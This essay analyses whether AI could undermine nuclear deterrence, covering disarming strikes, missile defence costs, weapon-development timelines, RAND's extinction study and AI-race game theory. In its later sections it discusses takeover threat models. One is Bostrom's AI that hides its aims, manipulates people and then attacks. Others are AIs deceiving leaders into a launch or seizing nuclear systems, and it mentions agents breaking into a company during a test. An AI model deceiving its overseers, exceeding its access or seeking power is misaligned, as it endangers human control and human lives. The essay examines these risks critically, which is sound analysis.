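Even perfect information about silos is of little use if the missiles have already been launched. Under launch on warning, a government fires when its sensors detect an attack, before anything has exploded. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could shorten the warning by firing missiles from submarines on low, fast paths, covering 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. China's western silo fields are roughly that far inland, so the submarines would have to come close to the Asian coast. Slower missiles aimed at other targets would still be in the air when the first ones exploded.

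An attacker could also interfere with nuclear command and control, so that the warning doesn't arrive or the order to retaliate doesn't get through. Winter-Levy considers such interference the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. AI already finds software flaws quickly. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to break into a warning system outright but might confuse or delay it. A delay of a few minutes could matter if the rest of the strike was ready.

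Many parts of these systems cannot be attacked through software. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network and use fairly old technology, though the systems that carry launch orders might be open to attack.

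An attacker would also struggle to find out whether its methods would work. Testing them on the real network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. The attacker might also lose access it had gained years in advance if the defender updated the system or discovered the intrusion.

Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a safe with a handwritten letter from the prime minister, telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure that its missiles would launch if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements make a disarming strike harder but increase the risk of launching by mistake.

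### Intercepting what is left

Missile defence has a poor record against large attacks. A warhead travels through space at around 20 times the speed of sound, and a defender has less than half an hour to detect it, predict its path and hit it. Decoys make this harder, because in space a light balloon moves exactly like a heavy warhead. Lalwani thinks that American defences would probably stop a single missile, but that their success rate would fall sharply against a large salvo.

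A missile defence has fewer warheads to stop if it is used after a first strike. If it stops 90 percent of them, 150 get through from an attack by 1,500, but only two from an attack by 20. The same defence could therefore be very useful to a country that has just destroyed most of Russia's missiles, even though it would be nearly useless to one waiting for Russia to attack.

President Trump's Golden Dome project is meant to protect the United States against missiles of all kinds, partly with interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Pimpale considers an even larger system, with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States considered a similar scheme, Brilliant Pebbles, in the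 1980s and later abandoned it because of the cost.

A space-based defence needs so many interceptors because they orbit the Earth, and only a few are near a launch site at any moment. Suppose each could reach a missile within 1,000 kilometres while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys. A circle of that radius covers about 1/160 of the Earth's surface, so out of 30,000 evenly spread interceptors, only about 185 would be in range of a given launch site. If the enemy launched 300 missiles together from one region, more than a hundred would get past even if every interceptor hit. If only a handful of missiles had survived an earlier attack, 185 interceptors might be plenty. The enemy can also shorten the time its missiles' engines burn, or destroy some interceptors to open a gap in the constellation before it launches.

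AI could help missile defences to predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys, and could help engineers to design lighter interceptors. But software that recognises decoys has to learn from examples, and rivals have strong reason to hide their decoys or stage misleading tests. Rivals could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and a state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy's country much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia.

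Goldstein and Salib suggest another way around it, in which a weaker state threatens to cause a nuclear winter by setting off its whole stockpile in a remote place. This seems unlikely to work, because a remote desert or ice field has very little to burn.

### Would a tenfold fall in costs be enough?

Pimpale accepts that most of these measures are too expensive today but argues that AI will lower their cost. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the defender will run out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI will cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same.

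In his own example, making interceptors ten times cheaper isn't enough. He describes their price falling from $10 million to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, so that an interceptor costs a tenth as much as a missile. That is a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would bring an interceptor to $1 million, the same price as a missile. The defender would still spend more than its rival if it fired two interceptors at each missile or had to shoot at a few decoys as well.

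The tenfold estimate also depends on large savings beyond research and administration. Pimpale draws on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which put 28 to 48 percent of their spending into research and development and another 21 to 22 percent into administration. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, parts and technicians' wages. If AI did all the research, development and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to just over three. To reach ten, direct costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

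Pimpale replies that parts are expensive largely because of the mental work that goes into them. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. Military products carry extra costs for paperwork and for staff with security clearances, which AI might also reduce. He doesn't assume any progress in robotics, which could cut costs further. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but it depends on AI spreading through the whole supply chain and on governments accepting much less human checking of nuclear-related equipment.

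The cost ratio between attacker and defender also seems to depend on whether the defender builds more silos and submarines or hides the ones it has. New silos and submarines are expensive, so an attacker with cheap missiles might match them. But netting, decoys and recorded submarine noises already cost very little, and a tenfold saving on satellites may not be enough to beat them.

### Where the forecasts part

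Pimpale and Winter-Levy agree about most of the technology. Both accept that AI will improve sensors, that the attacker has to succeed at everything, and that a rival will react. They disagree mainly about whether a lead in AI turns into working military systems faster than the other side can adapt.

Winter-Levy thinks the defender usually has time to respond, because tens of thousands of interceptors and an ocean full of drones would be visible for years before they were ready. He worries that software is an exception. If a country suddenly became much better at interpreting data it was already collecting, its rivals might not notice, and their launchers or submarines could be exposed for a time. He and Lalwani say their conclusion might no longer hold if AI went from below human level to far above it within months.

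Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are affiliated with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, are less confident that defenders can keep up. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of the new American missile submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They would prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could stop them all. The same slow procedures would hold back an attacker, unless AI sped up the attacker's shipyards and weapons factories more than the defender's.

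*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to justify trying. On this view, nuclear weapons would protect the weaker country only temporarily unless it developed comparable AI.

How much certainty a leader would need is a political question. Many academics hold that anything short of near-total success is pointless, because a few dozen surviving warheads could devastate the largest American cities. The opposing view, damage limitation, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and it has long been official American policy. On that view, AI could be very valuable without making a perfect strike possible, because it would make a threat to escalate more believable. Part of Pimpale's case depends on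 this view, because he writes of destroying almost all of a rival's forces and avoiding unacceptable damage.

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might doubt the claim, because the system would also have to have identified every decoy with certainty, or might believe it and still refuse to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a plan that nobody could test. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to disarm or conquer the Soviet Union.

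Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power. They warn against both underrating AI and assuming it could do anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the few people to have made a definite prediction. He expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but that this is far from obvious, partly because of the physics of seawater. They add that an AI superpower could gain a lot without a disarming strike. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over it, and a country with much better conventional forces could win many wars of that kind.

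The case that deterrence will hold is strongest for Russia, which has thousands of warheads, several ways to deliver them and a vast territory to hide them in. It is much weaker for North Korea, which has about 60 warheads, a small road network and no fleet of quiet submarines. If AI makes a disarming strike possible anywhere, it will probably be against a country like that. Even there, technology alone would not be enough. Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered destroying a small nuclear arsenal several times but have never done so in a crisis, partly because of alliances and the damage the weaker state could do with conventional weapons. North Korean artillery, for example, can reach Seoul.

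## What a superintelligence could add by inventing weapons

Better sensors, cheaper interceptors and faster targeting improve weapons that already exist. A superintelligence might also invent new kinds of weapons, and the highest estimates of AI's destructive power usually depend on that. We can't measure the destructive capacity of weapons that don't exist, but we can examine how an AI would get from an idea to a working arsenal and how much that depends on intelligence.

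### Machines that copy themselves

The best-known early version of the idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who imagined "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These were machines the size of large molecules that would build things by placing atoms. Some could copy themselves, and Drexler thought such replicators could be more potent than nuclear weapons, because a replicator would need only common elements and time, while devastating the Earth with bombs takes large amounts of special hardware and rare isotopes. As with a contagious pathogen, the harm would hardly depend on the initial number of copies.

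Drexler thought the main difference from nuclear weapons was subtlety, though. "A bomb can only blast things", he wrote, whereas tiny machines and AI systems could infiltrate, seize and govern a territory. Secret police, for example, would have many uses for invisible listening devices and none for a warhead. He also feared that governments with such machines would no longer need their people as workers and soldiers.

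Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book, and researchers disagree about whether one is possible. In 2003 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's manipulators would be too bulky to place single atoms and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated molecules. Cells prove that self-copying machines can exist, but not that engineers could make one out of tougher materials or get it to build weapons.

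Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, considered what armies would do with molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. He saw little value in exotic ways of killing people, arguing that killing is easy and the hard part is to "kill with impunity" when the enemy is numerous and well armed. For example, a germ that killed people with certain genes would endanger its makers and would be useless against an enemy whose machines could fight without people.

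Gubrud took the quiet disarming of an opponent more seriously. Sabotage devices as small as insects could enter a country in peacetime and disable its nuclear weapons at a set time. A country that also had deep shelters and huge numbers of interceptors might safely disarm even the United States. But he doubted that any country would get far enough ahead. Rivals would hurry to catch up, and politicians might not dare to attack a large arsenal even with a good chance of success. A threatened state could also use the new factories to build nuclear warheads, perhaps by the million.

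The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the AI itself the attacker in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, an AI improves itself until it far surpasses people at research and strategy. It hides its aims and gets humans to do the physical work it can't yet do. Once it no longer needs them, it attacks openly, possibly with self-copying machines already spread around the world in amounts too small to notice. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and expects a real superintelligence to find a better plan. This makes his argument hard to refute, since a flaw in one plan doesn't rule out others, but it also leaves no particular weapon whose feasibility anyone could check.

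Leopold Aschenbrenner, who is mainly concerned with states, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "even months of lead" in superintelligence could mean a decisive military advantage. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of discoveries into a decade, according to AI Law Wiki's summary of *Situational Awareness*. His historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much newer technology destroyed Iraq's army with few losses of its own.

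Gubrud had already warned against drawing lessons from that war, because Iraq was outnumbered, had no allies and was a generation behind. Aschenbrenner could answer that a country without superintelligence would be in the same position. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show whether better technology can overcome a nuclear deterrent. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That assessment doesn't test his military claims, which concern a technology that doesn't exist yet.

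Aschenbrenner also worries that a rogue state could steal the weights of a superintelligence and get designs for new weapons of mass destruction without doing the research itself. He thinks dozens of states might end up with such designs. Any state that got them would still have to build the weapons.

### From an idea to an arsenal

An invention adds destructive capacity only after research, design, testing, manufacture and deployment. AI can do much of the thinking in all five stages, but only research and design are mostly thinking.

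There is now some evidence that AI can automate research, but nearly all of it concerns research on AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and the figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still chose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

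A less encouraging independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Even if these systems improve quickly, weapons research may not speed up as much, because AI research is close to the easiest kind to automate. Its experiments are computer programs, so an AI can write one, run it and read the result without a physical test. A new missile engine has to be tested by burning real fuel. None of the developers' figures measures progress on engines, explosives or sensors.

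Design also happens largely on computers, and this works well where scientists understand the physics and have plenty of data. For example, an AI could try millions of wing shapes in a simulation. Computer design is less reliable in biology, where researchers had to make and test hundreds of AI-designed viruses to find the few that worked.

Testing takes time for a statistical reason as well as a physical one. Suppose a new weapon has to work with probability r, and its owner wants to be 95 percent confident that it does. If every test succeeds, the number of tests required is

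n = ln(0.05) / ln(r)

That gives about 300 tests for a reliability of 99 percent, and about 3,000 for 99.9 percent. Showing that a weapon is reliable enough to have a 95 percent chance of destroying all of 300 nuclear targets would take about 17,000 tests without a failure. Engineers avoid running so many tests by testing parts separately and simulating the rest. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons this way since 1992, but its simulations draw on more than 1,000 earlier nuclear tests. An invention based on new physics would have no such record, and rivals might notice the tests.

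Manufacture can lag far behind invention. The United States had a proven atomic bomb design and a monopoly in August 1945, but only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Germany built about 1,400 Me 262 jet fighters, which were faster than any Allied fighter, but only a few hundred fought because Germany lacked fuel, trained pilots and reliable engines.

Deployment takes longest when the weapon has to be near its target beforehand. Ukraine reportedly spent a year and a half preparing its attack on Russia's bombers, even though the drones it used already existed. An AI could plan such an operation quickly, but people or machines would still have to move everything into place without anyone noticing.

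The effect on a whole programme is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years.

| Step | Years now | Thinking ten times faster | Physical work twice as fast too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Design | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacture | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Deployment | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

An AI that did the research and design instantly would save only another 0.4 years, whereas doubling the speed of the physical work would save three. The table may understate the time AI could save, because a cleverer design might need fewer tests or use parts that existing factories already make. The steps can also overlap, as in the Manhattan Project, where construction of the factories began before the scientists had finished designing the bombs.

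### How much a few months are worth

Self-copying machines are important to this argument because they could remove the delay in manufacturing weapons. Gubrud supposed that a replicator might copy itself in fifteen minutes. At that rate, one kilogram of replicators would become about a billion kilograms in thirty doublings, or seven and a half hours. He thought a country might need as little as a day to build as many weapons as its supplies of matter and energy allowed.

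If two countries' output grows at the same rate, the leader's advantage in numbers is

2^(L/D)

where L is its lead and D is the time in which its output doubles. The same lead can therefore be overwhelming or almost worthless:

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 8,000 to 1 | Limited by raw materials |
| One month | 8 to 1 | Limited by raw materials |
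| One year | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Five years | 1.04 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

Ukraine's planned purchases of small attack drones tripled between 2024 and 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. That is very fast for a weapon, and Ukraine could buy many of the parts from existing factories. Even at that rate, a three-month lead would give an advantage of only about 1.3 to 1. The tenfold fall in costs that Pimpale expects wouldn't make a lead of a few months decisive unless factories could also expand much faster than they do now.

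The formula measures only quantity. A single new device might be worth more than any number of old ones, as the atomic bomb was in 1945. Aschenbrenner's claim about months therefore depends on either very fast production or an invention so powerful that a few would be enough.

### When a lead would be decisive

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to increase military power extremely rapidly, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement through their own projects. It would also have to undermine those states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The paper points out that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume it will meet both conditions, but doesn't itself argue that it will.

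Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish a strategic monopoly, which removes a rival's nuclear deterrent, from subnuclear dominance, which gives a country superiority in almost every kind of fighting but doesn't make it safe to threaten a nuclear rival's survival. Only a strategic monopoly would meet the condition about retaliation, and new weapons might bring only subnuclear dominance. Such weapons could still matter enormously to countries without nuclear weapons.

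Both conditions are harder to meet if AI spreads slowly. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) describes one camp that considers current AI overrated and another that regards it as powerful but "normal" technology, with people and institutions still in charge. The best-known statement of the second view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to use it. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could probably maintain rough military parity if AI spread through economies as gradually as Industrial Revolution technologies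 did.

War is one of the few things that make governments adopt technology quickly. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, and Ukraine began using small drones on a huge scale within about three years. The sceptics' examples of slow adoption come mostly from civilian life, where slow adopters faced no threat of attack. Still, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. If superintelligence arrives before capable robots are common, building anything comparable will need a similar workforce, which would be hard to hide.

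### RAND's attempt to describe the end of humanity

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. It considers only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The study comes from RAND, an American think tank that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

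The team considered three ways an AI might try to kill everyone. Even if it fired all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and the team thought that fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Pathogens came closer, because the team judged that a combination of them could probably be deadly enough in principle. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately.

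The third means was deliberately overheating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. According to Scientific American, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Making that much gas would take a large industry, and someone would have to hide its purpose.

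In all three cases, the AI would need to have human extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it without being discovered, and keep working after humans were gone. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, published a rebuttal, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group argues that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to the three means RAND chose, and that people can't work out what something much cleverer would do. The objection is fair, because three cases can't rule out a fourth. But it doesn't provide a mechanism that anyone could examine, and one reader complained in the comments that the Observatory hadn't offered a single concrete counterexample.

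A new weapon could also exceed nuclear arsenals in destructive capacity and still fall far short of causing extinction. RAND's team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people out of 8.2 billion, an attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of them. The largest nuclear war modelled by Xia and colleagues kills 360 million people directly, or a little over 4 percent. A weapon that killed 95 percent of humanity would kill more than twenty times as many but still leave 410 million people alive. The modelled nuclear war might also leave 5.3 billion people without food, which is still well short of everyone.

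RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore not evidence that AI can't become more destructive than nuclear weapons. An AI also doesn't have to invent anything to cause a nuclear war. RAND considered an AI that deceived leaders into launching or gained unauthorised control of nuclear systems, and the rebuttal points out that the report treats both as serious risks. In both cases the destruction would come from existing arsenals, and the AI would only decide to launch the weapons or deceive leaders into doing so.

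### An attacker with no cities

Deterrence would work differently on an AI that had its own aims. In the inequality p × C > G, C has to be the loss of something the attacker wants to keep. A government wants to keep its cities and its power, but an AI might have copies in many countries and care about none of those places, so destroying one might be a very small loss to it. Its victims also might not know where to aim a retaliatory strike.

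A superintelligence would still need electricity, chips and repairs. According to The Sociable, RAND researchers expect the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down if enough people die. A large nuclear war or a lethal pandemic would therefore be a poor strategy for today's kind of AI, whatever its goals. Unlike the threat of retaliation, this restraint doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker or decide to strike back.

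An AI in that position would gain more from making people obey than from killing them. The Observatory's rebuttal illustrates this with the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands. The Dutch armed forces then surrendered, leaving a country of nine million under occupation. On this view, an AI that wanted control would need to break the population's ability to resist, and could decide later what to do with them. It might not need much violence if it could spread persuasive falsehoods or steal money and hire people.

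The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam makes conquest look too easy, because German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands and the Dutch army had been losing for four days. Ukraine has suffered far more destruction without surrendering, and Iran's government survived the killing of its leaders. An AI without soldiers or police would have no obvious way to occupy a country that refused to obey it. It could threaten to cut off water or power, but the people it threatened would also be running its data centres and could switch them off.

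Robots would weaken that argument, because if they could run the power stations and chip factories, an AI would lose its practical reason to keep people alive. Drexler worried that governments could lose that reason too. In one exercise, RAND imagined an AI that controlled robots and drones as well as water and power supplies. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although it expects their benefits to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

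The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), suggest letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that an AI that profited from trading with people would have something to lose by attacking them. This might restrain AIs that are roughly as powerful as their trading partners, but an AI that could take everything by force would gain much less from a contract.

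All of this assumes an AI would develop such aims and pursue them for a long time, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Breaking into a company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face, falls far short of planning a takeover.

A government that wants superintelligence for its weapons could gain a decisive advantage from very rapid progress, but Katzke and Futerman argue that such progress would also make the AI hardest to control. If the AI could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear superpower, armed forces of that strength could not protect the government from it.

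## How AI-enabled weapons would affect strategic stability

Nuclear powers have fought many wars since 1945, and lost several of them, without using a nuclear weapon. They have used drones, guided missiles and cyberattacks much more readily, and AI is improving all of these. Whether these improvements make nuclear war more likely depends partly on why governments have not used nuclear weapons, and on whether the same reasons would keep them from using other weapons.

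### Explanations for the nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see the first use of nuclear weapons as wrong in itself. After Nagasaki, President Truman stopped further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. By the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons, although Iraq had none to retaliate with.

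Fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation. It accounts well for restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, but less well for American restraint in Vietnam, since North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons (though its allies did). Nuclear weapons may also not have been useful enough to justify the precedent that using them would set. In 1966 four scientists advising the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and argued against it on military grounds alone, because there were few good targets and American bases would be very exposed if the other side got such weapons too. *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (T. V. Paul, 2009) gives more weight than Tannenwald does to a state's interest in its reputation.

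Surveys suggest that the moral barrier to using nuclear weapons is weak among the American public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. People answering a survey don't face the consequences of the decision, so leaders may well be more careful.

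The explanations for why nuclear weapons have gone unused in war since 1945 have different implications for AI. A moral taboo on nuclear weapons wouldn't cover a drone swarm or a cyberattack, even one that killed as many people. If fear of retaliation restrains leaders, an AI that could prevent retaliation would remove that restraint. But if nuclear weapons have gone unused because they were seldom useful, better conventional weapons might make nuclear war less likely by leaving even fewer tasks that require a nuclear warhead.

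### Attacks that are easier to order

A leader can order a selective attack without breaking the nuclear taboo or destroying a city. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader with conventional weapons, and it is hard to imagine either using a nuclear weapon for that purpose. A leader can also start with one target and stop if the reaction is worse than expected. A cyberattacker may never have to admit responsibility.

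A problem for strategic stability is that nuclear powers have threatened to answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons but have been vague about which ones. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 mentioned "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear warning systems. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty, or to reliable information that a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones is crossing its border. Neither document specifies how many power stations or drones an attack would have to involve.

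Vagueness about which attacks would provoke retaliation can deter an attacker, who has to stay well below the likely threshold. It can also lead an attacker that has gotten away with small attacks to cross the threshold by mistake. Russia's restraint after Ukraine's drones hit its bombers may have led other governments to believe that such attacks are safe, although Russia might react differently to a similar attack by the United States.

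The victim can also misjudge what the attacker meant to hit. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and prompt nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. The public record is less clear. India struck an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but it denied hitting a suspected storage site, and no public evidence shows that an autonomous system chose either target. Pakistan's leaders had to guess India's intentions within hours.

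### How large a prize would justify a first strike?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is the smallest prize that would justify the attack. I is what the attacker loses by carrying it out, whatever the outcome. D is the harm from a catastrophe, here the damage the victim's retaliation would do, and π is the probability that the strike destroys the victim's arsenal before it can retaliate. The formula follows from comparing the attack with waiting, which Tan assumes is safe and therefore worth about zero. It has the same logic as the inequality p × C > G, with 1 − π as the probability of retaliation.

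Suppose an attacker would lose 1 unit by launching a strike and 100 units if the target retaliated. The middle column of the table shows how quickly the gain needed to make the strike worthwhile falls as the strike becomes more reliable.

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 9,010 |
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 |
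| 90% | 12 | 112 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 |

For an attack to be worthwhile at a 50 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than everything the attacker could lose, but at 99 percent a prize worth a fiftieth of that is enough. The table also shows that building a larger arsenal in response has limited effect. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of success, a victim that makes its retaliation ten times as damaging raises the required prize from 2 to 11. Hiding its weapons well enough to reduce the attacker's chance to 90 percent would raise the required prize slightly more.

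The formula treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, but a real strike might leave a few warheads intact. It also assumes that leaders weigh a 1 percent chance of losing 100 units the same as a certain loss of one unit. Most people would be more cautious if the units were cities.

### A race without the same brake

Tan's main argument is that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) lacks this restraint. In the model of that race, π is the probability that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its owner intends. If it is, the country that deploys it first wins the whole prize. If it isn't, both countries suffer the catastrophe, including the one that waited. Because the same expected loss appears on both sides of the comparison between leading and following, it cancels out, leaving

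V* = I / π

With the same cost of 1 and a 50 percent chance of alignment, a country would deploy its AI for a prize of just over 2, whether the loss from a catastrophe is 100 or a billion. If it considered only whether deployment was worth the risk, it would need a prize of 102 when the loss is 100. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region" because countries in it deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had deployed one. The range widens as the loss from a catastrophe grows.

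Distrust speeds up the race further. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. Deploying first would then reduce its expected loss from catastrophe by 5 units, more than the 1 unit it would lose by deploying. The country would therefore deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from going first.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival would deploy its own AI when the first country waits. If the rival would wait too, waiting avoids the catastrophe, and its size matters again. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which countries decide whether to race before the race has begun. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race is already under way. That is true,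 but a rival that is a year behind can't deploy immediately, and Tan accepts that a country with reliable proof of its lead could take the time to be careful.

The result also depends on the winner taking almost everything. If the loser got a quarter of the prize, the threshold would double to 4, and if the two countries split it equally, no prize would be large enough to make either rush. Tan assumes a winner so dominant that the loser can't retaliate, which would require the AI to defeat the loser's nuclear forces. A country whose missile submarines could survive would still have a lot if it came second, so it would have less reason to rush.

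### When fear is enough

Nuclear powers could end up in a similar race if waiting no longer seemed safe. Suppose a leader believes there is a probability q that the rival will strike first, and that being struck would also cost D. The threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − π − q)D) / π

If an attack has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize needed to justify it falls from 12 to about 1 when the leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of being attacked. Above 11 percent it falls below zero, so the leader would attack even with nothing to gain. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, because each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. The calculation is the same whether or not the rival could carry out a disarming strike or intends to.

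By the same formula, fear alone rarely justifies a first strike today. A leader whose strike had only a 50 percent chance of success would have to think the rival more likely than not to attack, and a country with no chance of disarming its rival gains nothing by striking first. Such a country would probably take other precautions, which have their own dangers.

A government that feared losing its missiles to an AI-enabled attack could build more warheads. China is already building more. A rival then has to guess whether the new warheads are insurance or preparation for an attack, and may build more itself. The government could also plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles arrive. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have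 involved far more than five. He was right, and the alarm turned out to have been triggered by sunlight on clouds. A government that expected to lose its missiles within minutes would have less time for that kind of judgement.

In a crisis, a country might also attack the satellites that could find its mobile launchers. James Acton points out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear operations. An attack meant to protect launchers could therefore look like an attempt to stop the other side from seeing a nuclear strike.

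A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind might also start a preventive war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have fought such wars before, but they see reasons to doubt that AI would cause one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A strike might not eliminate the rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious acceleration in a rival's AI might frighten leaders just as much. Taiwan adds to the risk because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

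Neither side is likely to know exactly how far behind it is. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, according to an essay for the Modern War Institute, but some senior American officials still didn't want to believe the result. Nothing similar would reveal that a rival had built a superintelligence. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go into a war expecting to win it.

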